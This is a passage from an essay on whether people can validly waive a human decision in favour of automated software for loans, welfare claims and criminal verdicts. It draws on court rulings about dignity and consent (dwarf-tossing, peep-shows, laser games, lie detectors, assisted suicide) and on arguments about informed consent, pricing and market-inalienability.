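Kuflik made a similar distinction for computers. He held that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or machine, but cannot reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be prepared to check periodically that the expert is working as they authorised it to, and to act to withdraw its authority if it isn't. By this standard, the borrower can reasonably let the machine decide one loan. A standing waiver that she can cancel would also be acceptable, if she could find out when she should cancel it.

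That is a demanding condition, because she sees one result a year and could hardly tell a sound scoring system from a faulty one. The bank sees thousands of results, and the bank handed its lending decisions to the software. Most of the oversight that Kuflik requires is therefore the bank's job, and her signing the waiver does not provide that oversight. Cancelling the waiver also helps her only if a competent person can still make the decision, which may not be the case if the bank has let its loan officers go by the eighth year.

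### Dignity as empowerment and dignity as constraint

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* observes that the concept has at different times produced strict prohibitions and empowered individuals. In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw*, Beyleveld and Brownsword (2001) named these two uses dignity as constraint and dignity as empowerment. Dignity as empowerment bases human rights on the intrinsic dignity of human beings, which it identifies with individual autonomy, so it protects a person's own choices. Dignity as constraint covers several approaches that start from duties, and it limits what people may choose, even for themselves. The French courts used dignity as a constraint in the Wackenheim case, when they upheld a ban on dwarf-tossing against the wishes of the man being thrown. The case is one of hundreds of rulings worldwide in which *Three Concepts of Dignity*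 finds some version of the idea.

If dignity is a form of empowerment, the bank respects the borrower by giving her a real choice, so she can object to being forced to deal with either a machine or a loan officer. Her consent then matters a great deal to whether the bank has respected her, and it can change what the treatment expresses. If dignity is a constraint, the law may require a loan officer whether or not she wants one. She must then accept the extra fifty euros and the ten days, because she has no authority to lower the standard of treatment.

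Beyleveld and Brownsword mainly favour empowerment, but they do not equate dignity with doing as one likes. They base dignity on "vulnerable agency", drawing on the moral theory of Alan Gewirth, who derived rights from what anyone needs in order to act at all. This could matter for the welfare claimant whose rent is due, because the welfare office could relieve the pressure under which he chooses an automated decision. Someone who wanted to empower him would ask for a faster human decision before supporting his freedom to waive one.

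The borrower is under no such pressure. Suppose a legislature bars her from getting the one-minute decision on the grounds that it would degrade her. She has read the terms, she knows what a loan officer could do for her, and she does not feel degraded. She could reply that the ban itself insults her dignity, and that the legislators are applying a general rule to her without regard to her circumstances, just as they accuse the machine of doing.

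A widespread view of autonomy supports her reply. Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, describes autonomy as the capacity and freedom to be the primary judge of how one's own life goes. That capacity limits what others, including the state, may do to competent adults, which is why others need their consent. Feinberg's rejection of what *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* calls hard paternalism leads to the same result. He held that the criminal law may prevent people from harming themselves only when their choice is less than substantially voluntary.

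Kant gives her some support too. He wrote that one can benefit other people only according to their own ideas of happiness, except for minors and the mentally deranged. He also doubted that a lord who deprives a serf of freedom and then looks after him is a benefactor. He called autonomy the basis of dignity, but by autonomy he meant a will that obeys only moral laws it could give to everyone, not getting the loan one prefers. The legislators may think that some treatment is wrong even if it suits the person who receives it, and may not be claiming to make her happier. So Kant does not settle the dispute, though his remarks make it awkward to quote him in support of protecting competent adults from their own informed choices.

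The force of her reply depends on why the law refuses her. Car buyers don't feel insulted that they can't buy a new car without brakes, partly because brakes also protect everyone else on the road. A rule meant only to protect her from degradation is different, because it replaces her judgment about her own treatment with someone else's. That seems disrespectful when, as with a loan, it is hard to see how the treatment degrades her.

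Mill suggested milder measures than a ban. If someone is about to step onto a bridge that is dangerous but not certain to collapse, others should warn him and then let him decide. The law may require a warning label on poison, since no buyer could want to be ignorant of what he is buying. The law could likewise require a bank to tell the borrower plainly what a loan officer might find that the software would miss. Mill also thought that people should be free to gamble in private, but he was wary of those who profit from encouraging them. He saw considerable force in the case against public gambling houses, though he would not say whether it justified punishing their keepers. A similar rule for loans would let the borrower have the automated decision she wants but stop the bank from steering her towards it.

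Brownsword, in *Human dignity, biolaw, and the basis of moral community*, argues that dignity, as currently contested, gives legislators no clear guidance, because its significance differs for utilitarians, human rights theorists and "dignitarians". He proposes to treat dignity as a precondition for any moral community, one in which people try to do the right thing and accept responsibility for what they freely choose. One borrower who picks a faster automated loan decision and accepts the result does not threaten such a community, but a state that convicted people without any official having to answer for the verdict might. If the state refused a defendant an automated verdict to avoid that threat, he could not fairly complain of an affront to his dignity, because the refusal would not rest on doubt about his ability to judge his own interests.

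## Court rulings on consent and dignity, from dwarf-tossing to lie detectors

Judges have several times had to decide whether an adult's consent makes it acceptable to treat them in a way that others find degrading. The German rulings on lie detectors are the closest to automated decisions, because they concern accused people in criminal courts who wanted to be tested by a machine. The most famous case is that of Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism who earned his living by letting customers in discotheques throw him.

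### The shows and the bans

Dwarf-tossing reached France from Australia around 1990, and Wackenheim began working for a company called Fun Production in July 1991. He wore a padded suit with a handle, which customers used to pick him up and throw him as far as they could onto an air bed. On 25 October 1991, the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned a show planned for that day in a local club. A month later, the interior minister asked prefects, the state's local representatives, to recommend such bans to mayors. The mayor of Aix-en-Provence also banned a show on 23 January 1992.

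Wackenheim and the company challenged both bans and won at first. French mayors may act to protect public order, which lawyers traditionally understood as safety, quiet and health. A mayor could also ban something for being immoral, but usually only if local circumstances made it a particular problem, as with a blasphemous film in a town of pilgrimage. In February 1992 the administrative court in Versailles annulled the Morsang ban because there were no such circumstances, and said the ban would be unlawful even if the show offended dignity. In October the court in Marseille annulled the Aix ban because it did not think the show offended dignity. Each court awarded 10,000 francs in compensation, and both towns appealed to France's highest administrative court.

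Patrick Frydman advised that court as its *commissaire du gouvernement*, who gives the judges an independent opinion and, despite the title, does not represent the government. His *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* (1995) is the fullest account of the dispute and reports Wackenheim's side with some sympathy. Before the shows, Wackenheim had been alone and out of work. The job gave him colleagues, 20,000 francs a month (about 3,000 euros) and, for the first time in his life, some ambitions. The bans took all this away in the name of his dignity. He could also point out that the minister responsible, who ran the police, would have trouble finding him another job because the police had a minimum height.

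Frydman found this argument morally embarrassing but did not think it changed the result. He called dignity an absolute concept that could not give way to each person's own view of it. He compared Wackenheim to an assault victim, whose consent does not make the assault lawful. He thought the pay made things worse, because dignity should not be for sale. He also relied on the effect on other people. The national association of people of small stature had condemned the shows, as had the actress Mimie Mathy, who has dwarfism herself. Frydman argued that letting Wackenheim's consent decide the matter would put one man's advantage above the need to spare a whole community humiliation.

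The argument about other people is by far the strongest of these. Wackenheim could not consent on behalf of everyone else with dwarfism. If the shows led strangers to treat them with more contempt, they were harmed by something they had not agreed to or earned money from. The argument that dignity is absolute is weaker because it does not explain why a judge knows better than Wackenheim what offends it. He presumably knew more than the judges did about the indignities of being very short in France in 1991.

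### What the Conseil d'État decided

On 27 October 1995 the Conseil d'État reversed both judgments. In the first ruling, *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge*, it held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so a mayor may ban an attraction that offends it, even without special local circumstances. It found that dwarf-tossing offends dignity by its very purpose, because it uses a person with a physical disability, presented as such, as a projectile. The mayor could therefore ban it even though the organisers had taken safety precautions and Wackenheim took part freely and for pay. Freedom of work and trade did not rule out the ban, because no lesser measure would have prevented the offence to public order.

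The court allowed mayors to ban the shows but did not require them to. *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency*, an article about Wackenheim's own view of the case, also stresses this point. Frydman thought that consistent mayors would ban the shows everywhere, but a mayor who allowed one would not have disobeyed the ruling. Throwing Wackenheim was not a crime either. The justice ministry had considered prosecutions but dropped the idea because no offence covered the shows.

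In Hohfeld's terms, the ruling is about the mayor's power, not Wackenheim's. The court decided that Wackenheim's agreement did not stop a public authority from banning the show for the public's sake. It did not have to decide whether he could release customers from a duty they owed him not to throw him, though perhaps he could. Anyone who cites the case to prove that a person cannot waive dignity is relying more on Frydman's opinion than on the judgment.

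The court did not make entirely clear whose dignity it meant to protect. The article on Wackenheim considers whether it was his own, society's idea of dignity, or that of people with dwarfism in general. It also argues that the courts never explained how the shows would disturb public order, so the ban rested entirely on dignity and may have enforced morality indirectly. People with dwarfism also disagree about dwarf-tossing. Florida banned it in 1989, and in 2001 a man who performed as "Dave the Dwarf" sued to overturn the ban.

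A power to ban whatever offends dignity could grow very wide, and Frydman took this danger seriously. In 1924 the same court had let a mayor ban a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene", which already looked dated in 1995. Frydman expected judges to keep the concept of dignity narrow, and thought that erotic shows, for instance, would fall outside it. The next test, the Conseil d'État's *Commune d'Arcueil* (1997), went as he hoped. A town defended a ban on advertising for message services that it considered immoral, partly on grounds of dignity, and lost because it offered nothing to support the claim.

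But in January 2014 the court relied on dignity again in a disputed order against a show by the comedian Dieudonné, as the textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* recounts. In that case the people with a complaint were those he insulted, and nobody on stage had consented to being degraded. This fits the view that dignity, as part of public order, mainly protects people other than the performer. The 1995 ruling is still a landmark in France. Morsang-sur-Orge's *Programme des Entretiens de Morsang sur Orge* (2025) announced a conference for the ruling's thirtieth anniversary and credited the ruling with giving public order an "immaterial" dimension.

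### "Dignity consists in having a job"

The European Commission of Human Rights declared Wackenheim's case inadmissible in 1996. He then took it to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. By then Fun Production had stopped the shows and he was unemployed again. He told the Committee that there was no work for people like him in France, and that his job did not offend dignity because "dignity consists in having a job". His lawyer asked whether courts would now rule on citizens' happiness.

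Most of the complaint in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) failed before the UN Human Rights Committee considered its merits. Wackenheim had not shown how the bans affected his liberty or his status as a legal person. He had never raised his right to a private life in the French courts, so he could not raise it before the Committee. France also pointed out that the Covenant does not protect freedom of work or trade. That left his claim of discrimination, since the ban applied only to people with dwarfism.

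The Committee found no discrimination. A difference in treatment is lawful if it has objective and reasonable grounds, and in the Committee's view the ban covered only people with dwarfism because only they could be thrown. It also found that France had shown the ban to be necessary for public order, which involved considerations of dignity compatible with the Covenant. The ban was not discriminatory merely because other activities might deserve a ban on similar grounds.

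The remark about who can be thrown is not very convincing, because customers could also have thrown a light adult of ordinary proportions some distance. Frydman had also said that low weight was not the main reason for the shows' appeal. The audience came to see a person with dwarfism. France gave the better answer when it told the Committee that the indignity came from the performers' particular physical characteristics.

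The Committee rejected one claim of discrimination. Neither it nor the Conseil d'État laid down a general rule that consent to an indignity is void. UN News overstated the Committee's views when it reported, in *UN panel adopts findings on individual complaints of human rights violations*, that the Committee had upheld a ban by the French courts. The mayors had imposed the bans, and the courts had allowed them.

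Nobody really answered Wackenheim's point about the job. A ban on degrading work does more for a worker's dignity if he has something better to go to, and Wackenheim was left unemployed. Similarly, a welfare claimant may want an automated decision because his rent is due. If the law refuses him one and a caseworker takes six weeks, he may well find the wait more degrading than a decision by software. The argument is weaker for the borrower, who can wait.

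### The woman in the booth and the laser game

German courts start from Article 1 of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, under which human dignity is inviolable. In 1981 the Federal Administrative Court relied on it in a case about peep-shows, in which customers in single booths pay to look at a naked woman who cannot see them. German trade law allows the authorities to refuse a licence for displays of people that offend good morals. The court held that a peep-show offends good morals because it makes the woman an object.

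*Peepshow* (Grupp, Stelkens and Hellmich, 2026), a model answer to an invented case for law students, sets out the court's reasoning and the dispute about it. The organiser markets the woman as an object for arousal and offers her to customers she cannot see. German lawyers speak of an *Automateneffekt*, meaning roughly that the customer gets to look at her as he would get goods from a vending machine. The court ruled against the show even though she had consented. It was concerned less with protecting her from herself than with keeping public commerce consistent with dignity as a value in its own right. A Bavarian court added in 1986 that such shows could encourage discrimination against all women.

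Grupp and colleagues acknowledge that the peep-show rulings are much disputed. Critics reply that dignity includes autonomy, so the state should not paternalistically tell a woman how to respect her own dignity. The Federal Administrative Court later put more weight on what most people find indecent, which is probably a worse reason because it would let a majority's distaste decide. In 2000 a Berlin administrative court refused to let the authorities invoke dignity against prostitutes who had clearly chosen their work.

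The *Automateneffekt* depends on details of the show, so it may not cover automated decisions, despite its name. Striptease remained lawful, as did prostitution in general, so neither nakedness nor payment was decisive. The model answer attributes the difference to the woman's control over what happens. A prostitute can choose her clients and remains an active participant, whereas the woman in the booth cannot see who is looking at her.

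Control might similarly distinguish one automated loan decision from another. A borrower who can see which facts the software uses, correct them, add an explanation and ask for human review still has some control, while one who submits a form and receives a bare refusal has hardly any. If lack of control is what makes the process degrading, a legislature could require banks to offer these options without banning automated decisions.

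The second German case concerned a game in which all the players had agreed to take part. A company called Omega ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser guns at sensors on the walls and on one another's jackets. In September 1994 the city's police authority banned firing at people, which it called "playing at killing", and threatened a fine of 10,000 marks for each game that broke the ban. Omega challenged the ban all the way to the Federal Administrative Court. That court thought the ban was lawful in Germany, but asked the European Court of Justice whether it broke European Community law, because Omega used equipment and a form of the game from a British supplier.

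The judgment that followed, reprinted in Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law*, records the German judges' view that dignity cannot be waived for the sake of entertainment. They worried that the game could awaken or strengthen in a player an attitude that denies other people's right to respect, but did not claim that the players degraded each other. If the game does this, the other player's consent is irrelevant, because the harm is to how the shooter will regard people who are not playing. A comparable worry about automated decisions is that bank staff who see only scores will come to think of applicants as scores, and a single borrower's consent would not remove it. Both worries are claims about psychology, and nobody should accept them without evidence.

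The remark about waiver came from the German court and was not part of the European court's holding. The European judges had to decide whether Germany could restrict a British company's services to protect dignity. On 14 October 2004 they held that it could, and the European Court of Justice's press release on the case is headlined *Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany* (2004). They found the ban proportionate because it covered only the version of the game in which players shot at people. Other member states did not have to share Germany's idea of dignity, and the same game remained lawful in Britain.

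### A machine that an accused person wants

A polygraph, or lie detector, records bodily signs of arousal, such as changes in pulse, breathing and sweating, while someone answers questions. In the control-question test, the examiner compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other uncomfortable questions. In the guilty-knowledge test, the examiner looks for stronger reactions to details that only the offender should recognise. An accused person who insists he is innocent may have good reason to want such a test, particularly when the case is his word against someone else's.

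In February 1954 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, barred lie detector tests from criminal proceedings, even when the accused expressly agreed. The court relied on human dignity and freedom of the will. The thought is that an accused person can choose whether to speak and what to say but cannot choose how much his hands sweat, so the machine gets an answer from his body that he has not decided to give. Austria's Supreme Court (OGH) adopted the rule in 1977, citing the German decision. According to the Austrian headnote, the ban covers preliminary inquiries as well as trials and applies even if the accused agrees to the test.

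Section 136a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure made it natural to disregard consent. It bans certain ways of questioning an accused person, including ill-treatment, exhaustion, drugs, deception, hypnosis, and unlawful threats and promises. Under its third subsection, the ban applies even if the accused consents, and a court may not use a statement obtained in one of these ways even if he agrees to its use. He therefore cannot waive the protection before the questioning or afterwards, even when he knows what he said and thinks it would help him.

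This is one of the clearest examples of an unwaivable right in law. But subsection 3 does not settle which methods are banned, and the section does not mention the polygraph. The dispute is therefore over whether a voluntary polygraph test interferes with free will as hypnosis does. If it does, consent is irrelevant. Otherwise, subsection 3 does not apply. A legislature that wanted to make human judgment unwaivable in criminal cases could copy this drafting and explicitly list automated verdicts as banned, which would leave less room for dispute in court.

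In 1981 the Federal Constitutional Court also rejected the lie detector on grounds of dignity. The question returned to the Federal Court of Justice in 1998 in two cases that the German weekly Jungle World reported at the time. Two men convicted of sexually abusing children denied the charges. Both had voluntarily taken lie-detector tests, and the trial judges had refused to consider the favourable results. The federal prosecutors compared the value of such a test to tossing a coin and warned of a return to the Inquisition. Until then only one local court, in Malchin, had admitted a polygraph report in a criminal trial, in which it acquitted a man accused of rape.

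On 17 December 1998 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) abandoned its 1954 position. According to the headnotes of the ruling (BGH, 1998), a polygraph test that the accused takes voluntarily breaches neither the constitution nor section 136a. A parallel ruling from the same day (BGH, 1998) has the same first headnote. The men still lost, because the court held that the control-question test is wholly unsuitable as evidence. It held the same of the guilty-knowledge test, at least by the time of the trial, when an innocent defendant has also learned the details of the crime. Another panel of the BGH later relied on the ruling to dismiss a similar complaint. The case note *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel* reports that the court went a little further in 2010, taking the view that the objections to the control-question test would stand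 even if a result had some slight value as evidence.

Vieten (2023) explains in *Die (Un)zulässigkeit des Lügendetektors* that a polygraph measures arousal but cannot show what caused it. An innocent man may sweat because he is afraid of prison. An accused person can waive a protection that exists for his sake, but his consent cannot make a worthless result informative.

The value of a lie detector result depends on how reliable the test is. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 accused people take the test, half of them guilty. If the test were no better than a coin toss, it would clear 50 of the guilty and 50 of the innocent, and a judge would learn nothing from a pass. If a better test cleared 90 of the innocent and 20 of the guilty, only 18% of the 110 people who passed would be guilty, and a pass could well be enough to raise a reasonable doubt. An innocent defendant would have a strong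 complaint if the court refused to consider such a result.

The change of reasoning in 1998 mattered even though it did not help the men. The dignity objection the court made in 1954 applies however good the machine becomes, whereas an objection based on reliability lasts only as long as the machine is unreliable. Software is improving much faster than the polygraph did, so the case for human verdicts may not last if it rests on accuracy.

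According to Jungle World, the judges in 1998 found no violation of dignity partly because the tests give "no insight into the soul". That reasoning depends on the polygraph being crude. A machine that could tell what an accused person was thinking would provide better evidence but be a more serious intrusion, and the court might then have to return to the argument it had given up. The headnotes instead emphasize the accused's voluntary participation, a reason that would probably apply to a better machine too.

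The lie detector also differs from an automated verdict because it gives a human judge one more piece of evidence, and the judge still decides. A court that sees no affront to dignity in a voluntary polygraph test has not ruled on software that replaces the judge. The strict ruling of 1954 applies more easily to such software, since it would be odd for a court to reject a machine's evidence but let a machine convict.

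### Dignity on the side of the person choosing

In all these cases somebody appealed to dignity to override a choice. On 26 February 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court instead relied on dignity to protect a choice, when it declared section 217 of the Criminal Code void. Since 2015 the section had punished anyone who offered help with suicide as a regular service. Seriously ill people, doctors and assisted-suicide associations had challenged it.

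The court held that the right of personality, which it derives from personal freedom together with human dignity, includes a right to a self-determined death. A person may take his own life and accept help from others willing to give it. The right does not depend on being ill or on having reasons that meet an objective standard of good sense. The court rejected the objection that someone who kills himself gives up his dignity along with the life it depends on, and held that a free decision to die is itself an expression of dignity, though the last one. This view differs greatly from that of Kant, whose idea of dignity German lawyers often cite.

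The judges accepted that a wish to die is not always free, and that the legislature could protect people, especially the old and the sick, from pressure. It could require counselling, waiting periods or checks on the associations. Nobody has a duty to help, but section 217 had made help practically impossible to get, and protecting people's autonomy could not justify leaving them with no way to exercise it.

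The 2020 suicide ruling is hard to reconcile with the 1981 peep-show ruling, which rests on the same article of the constitution. Suicide is an intensely personal decision, while a peep-show is a public business, and this explains why the state should be slower to interfere with suicide. It does not explain why a woman's own understanding of her dignity counts for so little in the peep-show case. In Beyleveld and Brownsword's terms, the 2020 court treated dignity as empowerment, while the 1981 court treated it as constraint. The later judgment did not overrule the earlier one, and a German court could still cite either.

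The 2020 judgment makes it harder to argue that dignity itself forbids the borrower to choose an automated decision. If a competent adult's decision to die is compatible with her dignity, then surely so is her decision to let software read her bank statements. But the judgment does not give her a constitutional right to the one-minute loan, because the court protected a decision central to who a person is, and how a bank processes a loan application is not central in that way.

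### From the nightclub to the bank and the courtroom

The French ruling, the Committee's views and the Omega judgment all concern what public authorities may ban, and none required a ban. A country could cite them to defend outlawing automated loans in the name of dignity, but it could also allow such loans without contradicting them. They offer much less guidance on whether a person's waiver is valid where no law forbids it. To answer that question, it helps to ask which features of the cases influenced the judges, and whether the loan, the welfare claim and the criminal verdict share them.

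| What moved the courts | Where it mattered | The one-minute loan | The welfare claim | The automated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public spectacle | Dwarf-tossing, peep-show, laser game | Absent | Absent | Partly present, as courts convict in public |
| Harm to a group's standing | Dwarf-tossing, peep-show | Present only if the bank reserves its staff for favoured customers | Likely if claimants get machines where other citizens get officials | Possible if mainly poor defendants accept the offer |
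| The state uses the method itself | Lie detector | Absent with a private bank | Present | Present |
| Unreliable results | Lie detector | The bank can check scores against repayments | The agency can have caseworkers redo a sample | Often nobody can find out who was really guilty |

The loan has almost nothing in common with the shows. Nobody watches it or enjoys seeing the borrower turned into a number. To use Wackenheim's case against her, someone would have to show that automated lending lowers the standing of a group. This could happen if, for example, a bank kept its loan officers for customers with more than 100,000 euros in savings and sent everyone else to the software. Being sent to the software would then mark people as second-class customers, and one customer's cheerful acceptance would not change that for the others. But the objection would be to how the bank sorts its customers,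 and it would disappear if the bank offered everybody the same two options at the same two prices, as in the original example.

A state that limits its own methods interferes less with a person's freedom than one that limits what he may arrange with others, so it needs less justification for disregarding his consent. When the mayor of Morsang banned the show, he stopped Wackenheim from doing something with other willing adults. The Federal Court of Justice left people free to take a polygraph test, as the two men had, and only refused to consider the results. This difference makes an unwaivable human decision easier to defend in a criminal court or a welfare office than in a bank. Refusing a waiver can still harm the defendant, because he cannot go to another court as a borrower can go to another bank, and he may have to wait extra months in a cell for a human decision.

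The three examples also differ in how easily reliability can be measured. A lender finds out within a year or so whether the people it approved have repaid, although it never learns about those it turned away. A criminal court seldom learns whether its verdicts were correct. If software agreed with human judges in 98% of past cases, that would show that it predicts judges well, but the judges may have been wrong in some of those cases. Nobody can therefore estimate the software's error rate with much confidence. A defendant cannot learn how likely it is to get his case wrong before he agrees to an automated verdict, and the public in whose name it would convict him cannot learn this either. Human judges' error rates are also hard to estimate, so this argument does not prove that they are more accurate.

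## When agreement to an automated decision is free and informed

Ethicists generally hold that consent counts only if the person is competent, has the relevant information and chooses voluntarily. A defendant who cannot find out how often the software convicts innocent people lacks relevant information, even if he signs a form accepting its verdict. It is doubtful that his signature should release the court from providing a human judge, even if the law lets him waive one. A waiver of a human decision also requires a real alternative, because someone who could only get an automated decision did not choose it. Laws add further tests, such as the GDPR's requirement of explicit consent, but a person can consent explicitly without understanding what she is agreeing to.

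### What makes a waiver valid

Competence is the ability to understand and weigh a particular choice. Nearly every adult who can take out a loan can also decide who should assess it, so competence will seldom be the problem at the bank. But competence depends on the choice as well as the person. A customer who can easily compare interest rates of 6.0% and 6.5% may be unable to weigh a waiver that covers every decision the bank makes about her for ten years.

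A choice is voluntary if nobody obtained it by threats, deception or manipulation. A bank could easily manipulate customers by giving the software a large green button and hiding the loan officer behind a grey link. Hardship is more difficult to assess. Desperation alone does not invalidate consent, since a desperate patient with appendicitis can validly consent to surgery. A welfare claimant who agrees to an automated decision because his rent is due is also desperate, but the agency, unlike the surgeon, may have helped cause the problem by delaying his claim. Suppose the agency ought to decide claims within two weeks but employs so few caseworkers that they take six. If it then offers him a decision today in return for giving up a caseworker's decision, it is partly offering speed that it already owed him. It should not be able to rely on an agreement that its own failure produced.

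A real alternative has to exist, and it has to be good enough that a sensible person might take it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) point out in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that New York City requires employers who use certain hiring software to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but not to provide one. A candidate who reads such a notice and carries on has hardly made a choice. The borrower may also lack a real alternative. The research institute HIIG found that several people usually take part in a lending decision, including risk analysts and the front-desk staff who accept applications. If her 50 euros buy a conversation with someone at the front desk who cannot change the result, she had no human decision to give up.

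### Agreeing to criteria one cannot see

The borrower has to guess whether the software will miss something that a loan officer would catch, and she cannot guess well without knowing which information the software uses. Orwat and colleagues attribute this opacity to the number of variables, the way the systems learn, trade secrets, and how little effort organisations put into making their systems understandable. Personalised results also make it hard for a customer to compare her treatment with anyone else's. They worry that people then struggle to detect and contest a bad outcome, but the same ignorance also affects consent beforehand. If the software counts payments she missed while in hospital and cannot take the reason into account, she should probably pay for the officer. If it ignores anything older than two years and her illness was three years ago, paying for the officer would waste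 her money.

A full list of criteria might not help her much. A model can combine hundreds of variables, and she would learn about as much from their names as a patient learns about a pill from its chemical formula. Patients can validly agree to take drugs they don't understand, because a doctor tells them how often the drug works, what the side effects are and what else they could try. Without publishing its formula, the bank could similarly tell her how often the software and the bank's own officers each wrongly refuse people, what kinds of facts the software cannot consider and what she can do if it refuses her.

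The comparison with medicine is limited, because few patients mind how a drug works as long as it works, but a borrower may object to a criterion even if it predicts well. If the software lowered her score because her neighbours had defaulted, her agreement to "automated assessment" should not count as agreement to that. So the bank should also disclose any criterion that would surprise its customers. She cannot see how a loan officer reasons either, but she has dealt with people all her life and has some idea of the mistakes they make.

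Disclosing the use of AI can change whether people take part. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers said that AI would do the matching than when they said a human would or didn't say. An employer that doesn't disclose its software will therefore receive applications from some people who would not have applied had they known, and it cannot treat those applications as consent to an automated decision.

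An organization that lets people choose between a human and a machine can judge them by that choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, built on data from an experiment in which some job applicants could choose a human or an AI interviewer. In the model, employers who treat the choice as evidence of ability hire more accurately, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if employers had assigned interviewers at random, even when everybody knows how employers interpret the choice. A bank might likewise notice that customers who ask for a loan officer tend to have something to explain, and mark them down for asking. Telling a borrower about this would make her choice better informed but less free. It would be simpler to forbid the bank to use her choice in its assessment.

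Much of the difficulty with agreement disappears if a loan applicant keeps the right to human review and can decide whether to use it after seeing the automated result. This need not cost the bank much. Suppose an officer's review costs 50 euros and the software refuses ten applicants in every hundred. Reviewing all ten refusals would cost 500 euros, or about 5.56 euros for each of the ninety approved borrowers. Having an officer review every application would cost ten times as much.

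### A discount for the machine or a penalty for the human

The bank would call the 50 euros a discount for accepting the software, and an irritated customer would call it a penalty for wanting a person. The sums are the same, but the description matters because a discount gives her an attractive extra option, while a penalty charges her for something she already had. In his essay "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick similarly argued that whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on how it compares with the normal or morally expected course of events. Several such baselines could apply to the borrower's case.

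| Baseline | Interest at the baseline | The machine at 600 euros | The officer at 650 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year an officer decided every loan at 6.5% | 650 euros | A discount of 50 | No change |
| Last year an officer decided every loan at 6.0% | 600 euros | The old price without the officer | A penalty of 50 |
| The bank charges everyone alike, and one borrower in five uses an officer | 610 euros | A discount of 10 | A penalty of 40 |
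| The law entitles her to an officer at no extra charge | 600 euros | No discount | A penalty of 50 |

The bank's past rate is a poor baseline because the bank controls it. It could raise its rate to 6.5% in the spring and announce a discount in the autumn. The legal baseline is better, but we still have to decide what the right includes. A right to something doesn't always include getting it free. People have a right to hire a lawyer but usually pay the bill themselves.

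If the right leaves the price open, a fair surcharge depends on what the officer costs the bank. If the officer's time costs 50 euros, a surcharge of 50 euros just covers it. If it costs 20, the other 30 are either profit or a way to discourage people from asking. Setting the surcharge as a percentage is also a little suspicious. Half a percentage point comes to 50 euros on this loan, but to 5 euros on a loan of 1,000 and 500 euros on a loan of 100,000, and an officer is unlikely to spend a hundred times as long on the larger loan. A bank that only wanted to recover its costs would probably charge something closer to a flat fee.

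The officer may also earn back some of that cost. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide with the help of an AI model's recommendations. The officers added more to profits when decisions drew on more soft information, roughly what an officer learns about a business that does not fit in a spreadsheet. In an experimental trust game reported in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm, because they said the lender seemed to have made little effort. If real borrowers feel the same, the automated loan costs the bank slightly more than it appears to, and the fair surcharge for an officer is smaller. Both effects are probably modest for a routine personal loan.

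A 50-euro surcharge also matters more to borrowers with less money. For a borrower with 12,000 euros a year left after her bills, paying for the officer would take 0.4% of that money, while for one with 480 euros left it would take more than a tenth. The poorer borrower's choice of the software is still valid, since poor people validly buy the cheaper option every day, and a bank that ignored her consent would simply charge her 650 euros. But her signature is weaker evidence that she was content to do without a person. A useful test is whether she would still choose the software if both options cost the same. The borrower with the clean record would, because it saves her ten days. A customer who would switch to the officer chose the software for its price. Choosing on price is unobjectionable if a human decision is a kind of insurance, but more troubling if it is a mark of equal standing.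 The bank could waive the surcharge for people on low incomes, as many courts do with their fees, without taking the cheaper option from anyone.

### Things that people may give up but not sell

Margaret Jane Radin, an American legal scholar, introduced the term "market-inalienability" in a 1987 article of that name. Something is market-inalienable if its holder may give it away but may not sell it. In most countries a person may donate a kidney but not sell one, and parents may give up a child for adoption but not for money. Radin thought that some things are so closely tied to a person's identity and flourishing that treating them as goods with a price distorts people's understanding of themselves. She also worried that a market in something could change its meaning for people who never sell it.

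Under market-inalienability, the borrower could choose the software, but the bank could not reward her for it. All borrowers would pay the same interest, which is 610 euros if one in five still uses an officer and more if the equal price leads others to do so. The software would still give her an answer in one minute. The time she saves is not a payment, because it comes from how the software works, unless the bank deliberately delays the applications its officers handle.

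Radin's reasons do not fit the loan well. A loan officer's attention is not part of the borrower the way her kidney is, and people pay tutors and therapists for human attention without degrading anyone. Radin's worry that selling something changes its meaning has more force. If people have to pay extra to deal with a person, doing so may come to seem like an upgrade, such as extra legroom on a flight. That is a nuisance at a bank, but it would be a serious objection to paying welfare claimants a bonus for giving up the caseworker, because a welfare office deals with people as equal citizens.

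Radin recognised that bans on sale can hurt the people they are meant to protect. A ban spares poor people the pressure to sell something valuable, but it also leaves them poor. She called this the double bind. It is mild for bank borrowers. Under the equal price of 610 euros, a poor borrower who wants the software loses 10 euros, and one who wants the officer gains 40. The double bind is much harsher for the defendant. If a court offered him two years in prison instead of four for accepting an automated verdict, a ban on the bargain could leave him in prison two years longer. But the offer would also press an innocent man to give up the judge who might have acquitted him. Someone could reasonably let defendants choose an automated verdict for its speed and still forbid courts to reward that choice with shorter sentences.

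Radin also defended "incomplete commodification", under which the law allows a sale but restricts its terms. That seems right for the loan. The law could let the bank charge for an officer, up to what the officer costs, without treating half a percentage point of interest as too important to bargain over.

### What claimants would trade for speed

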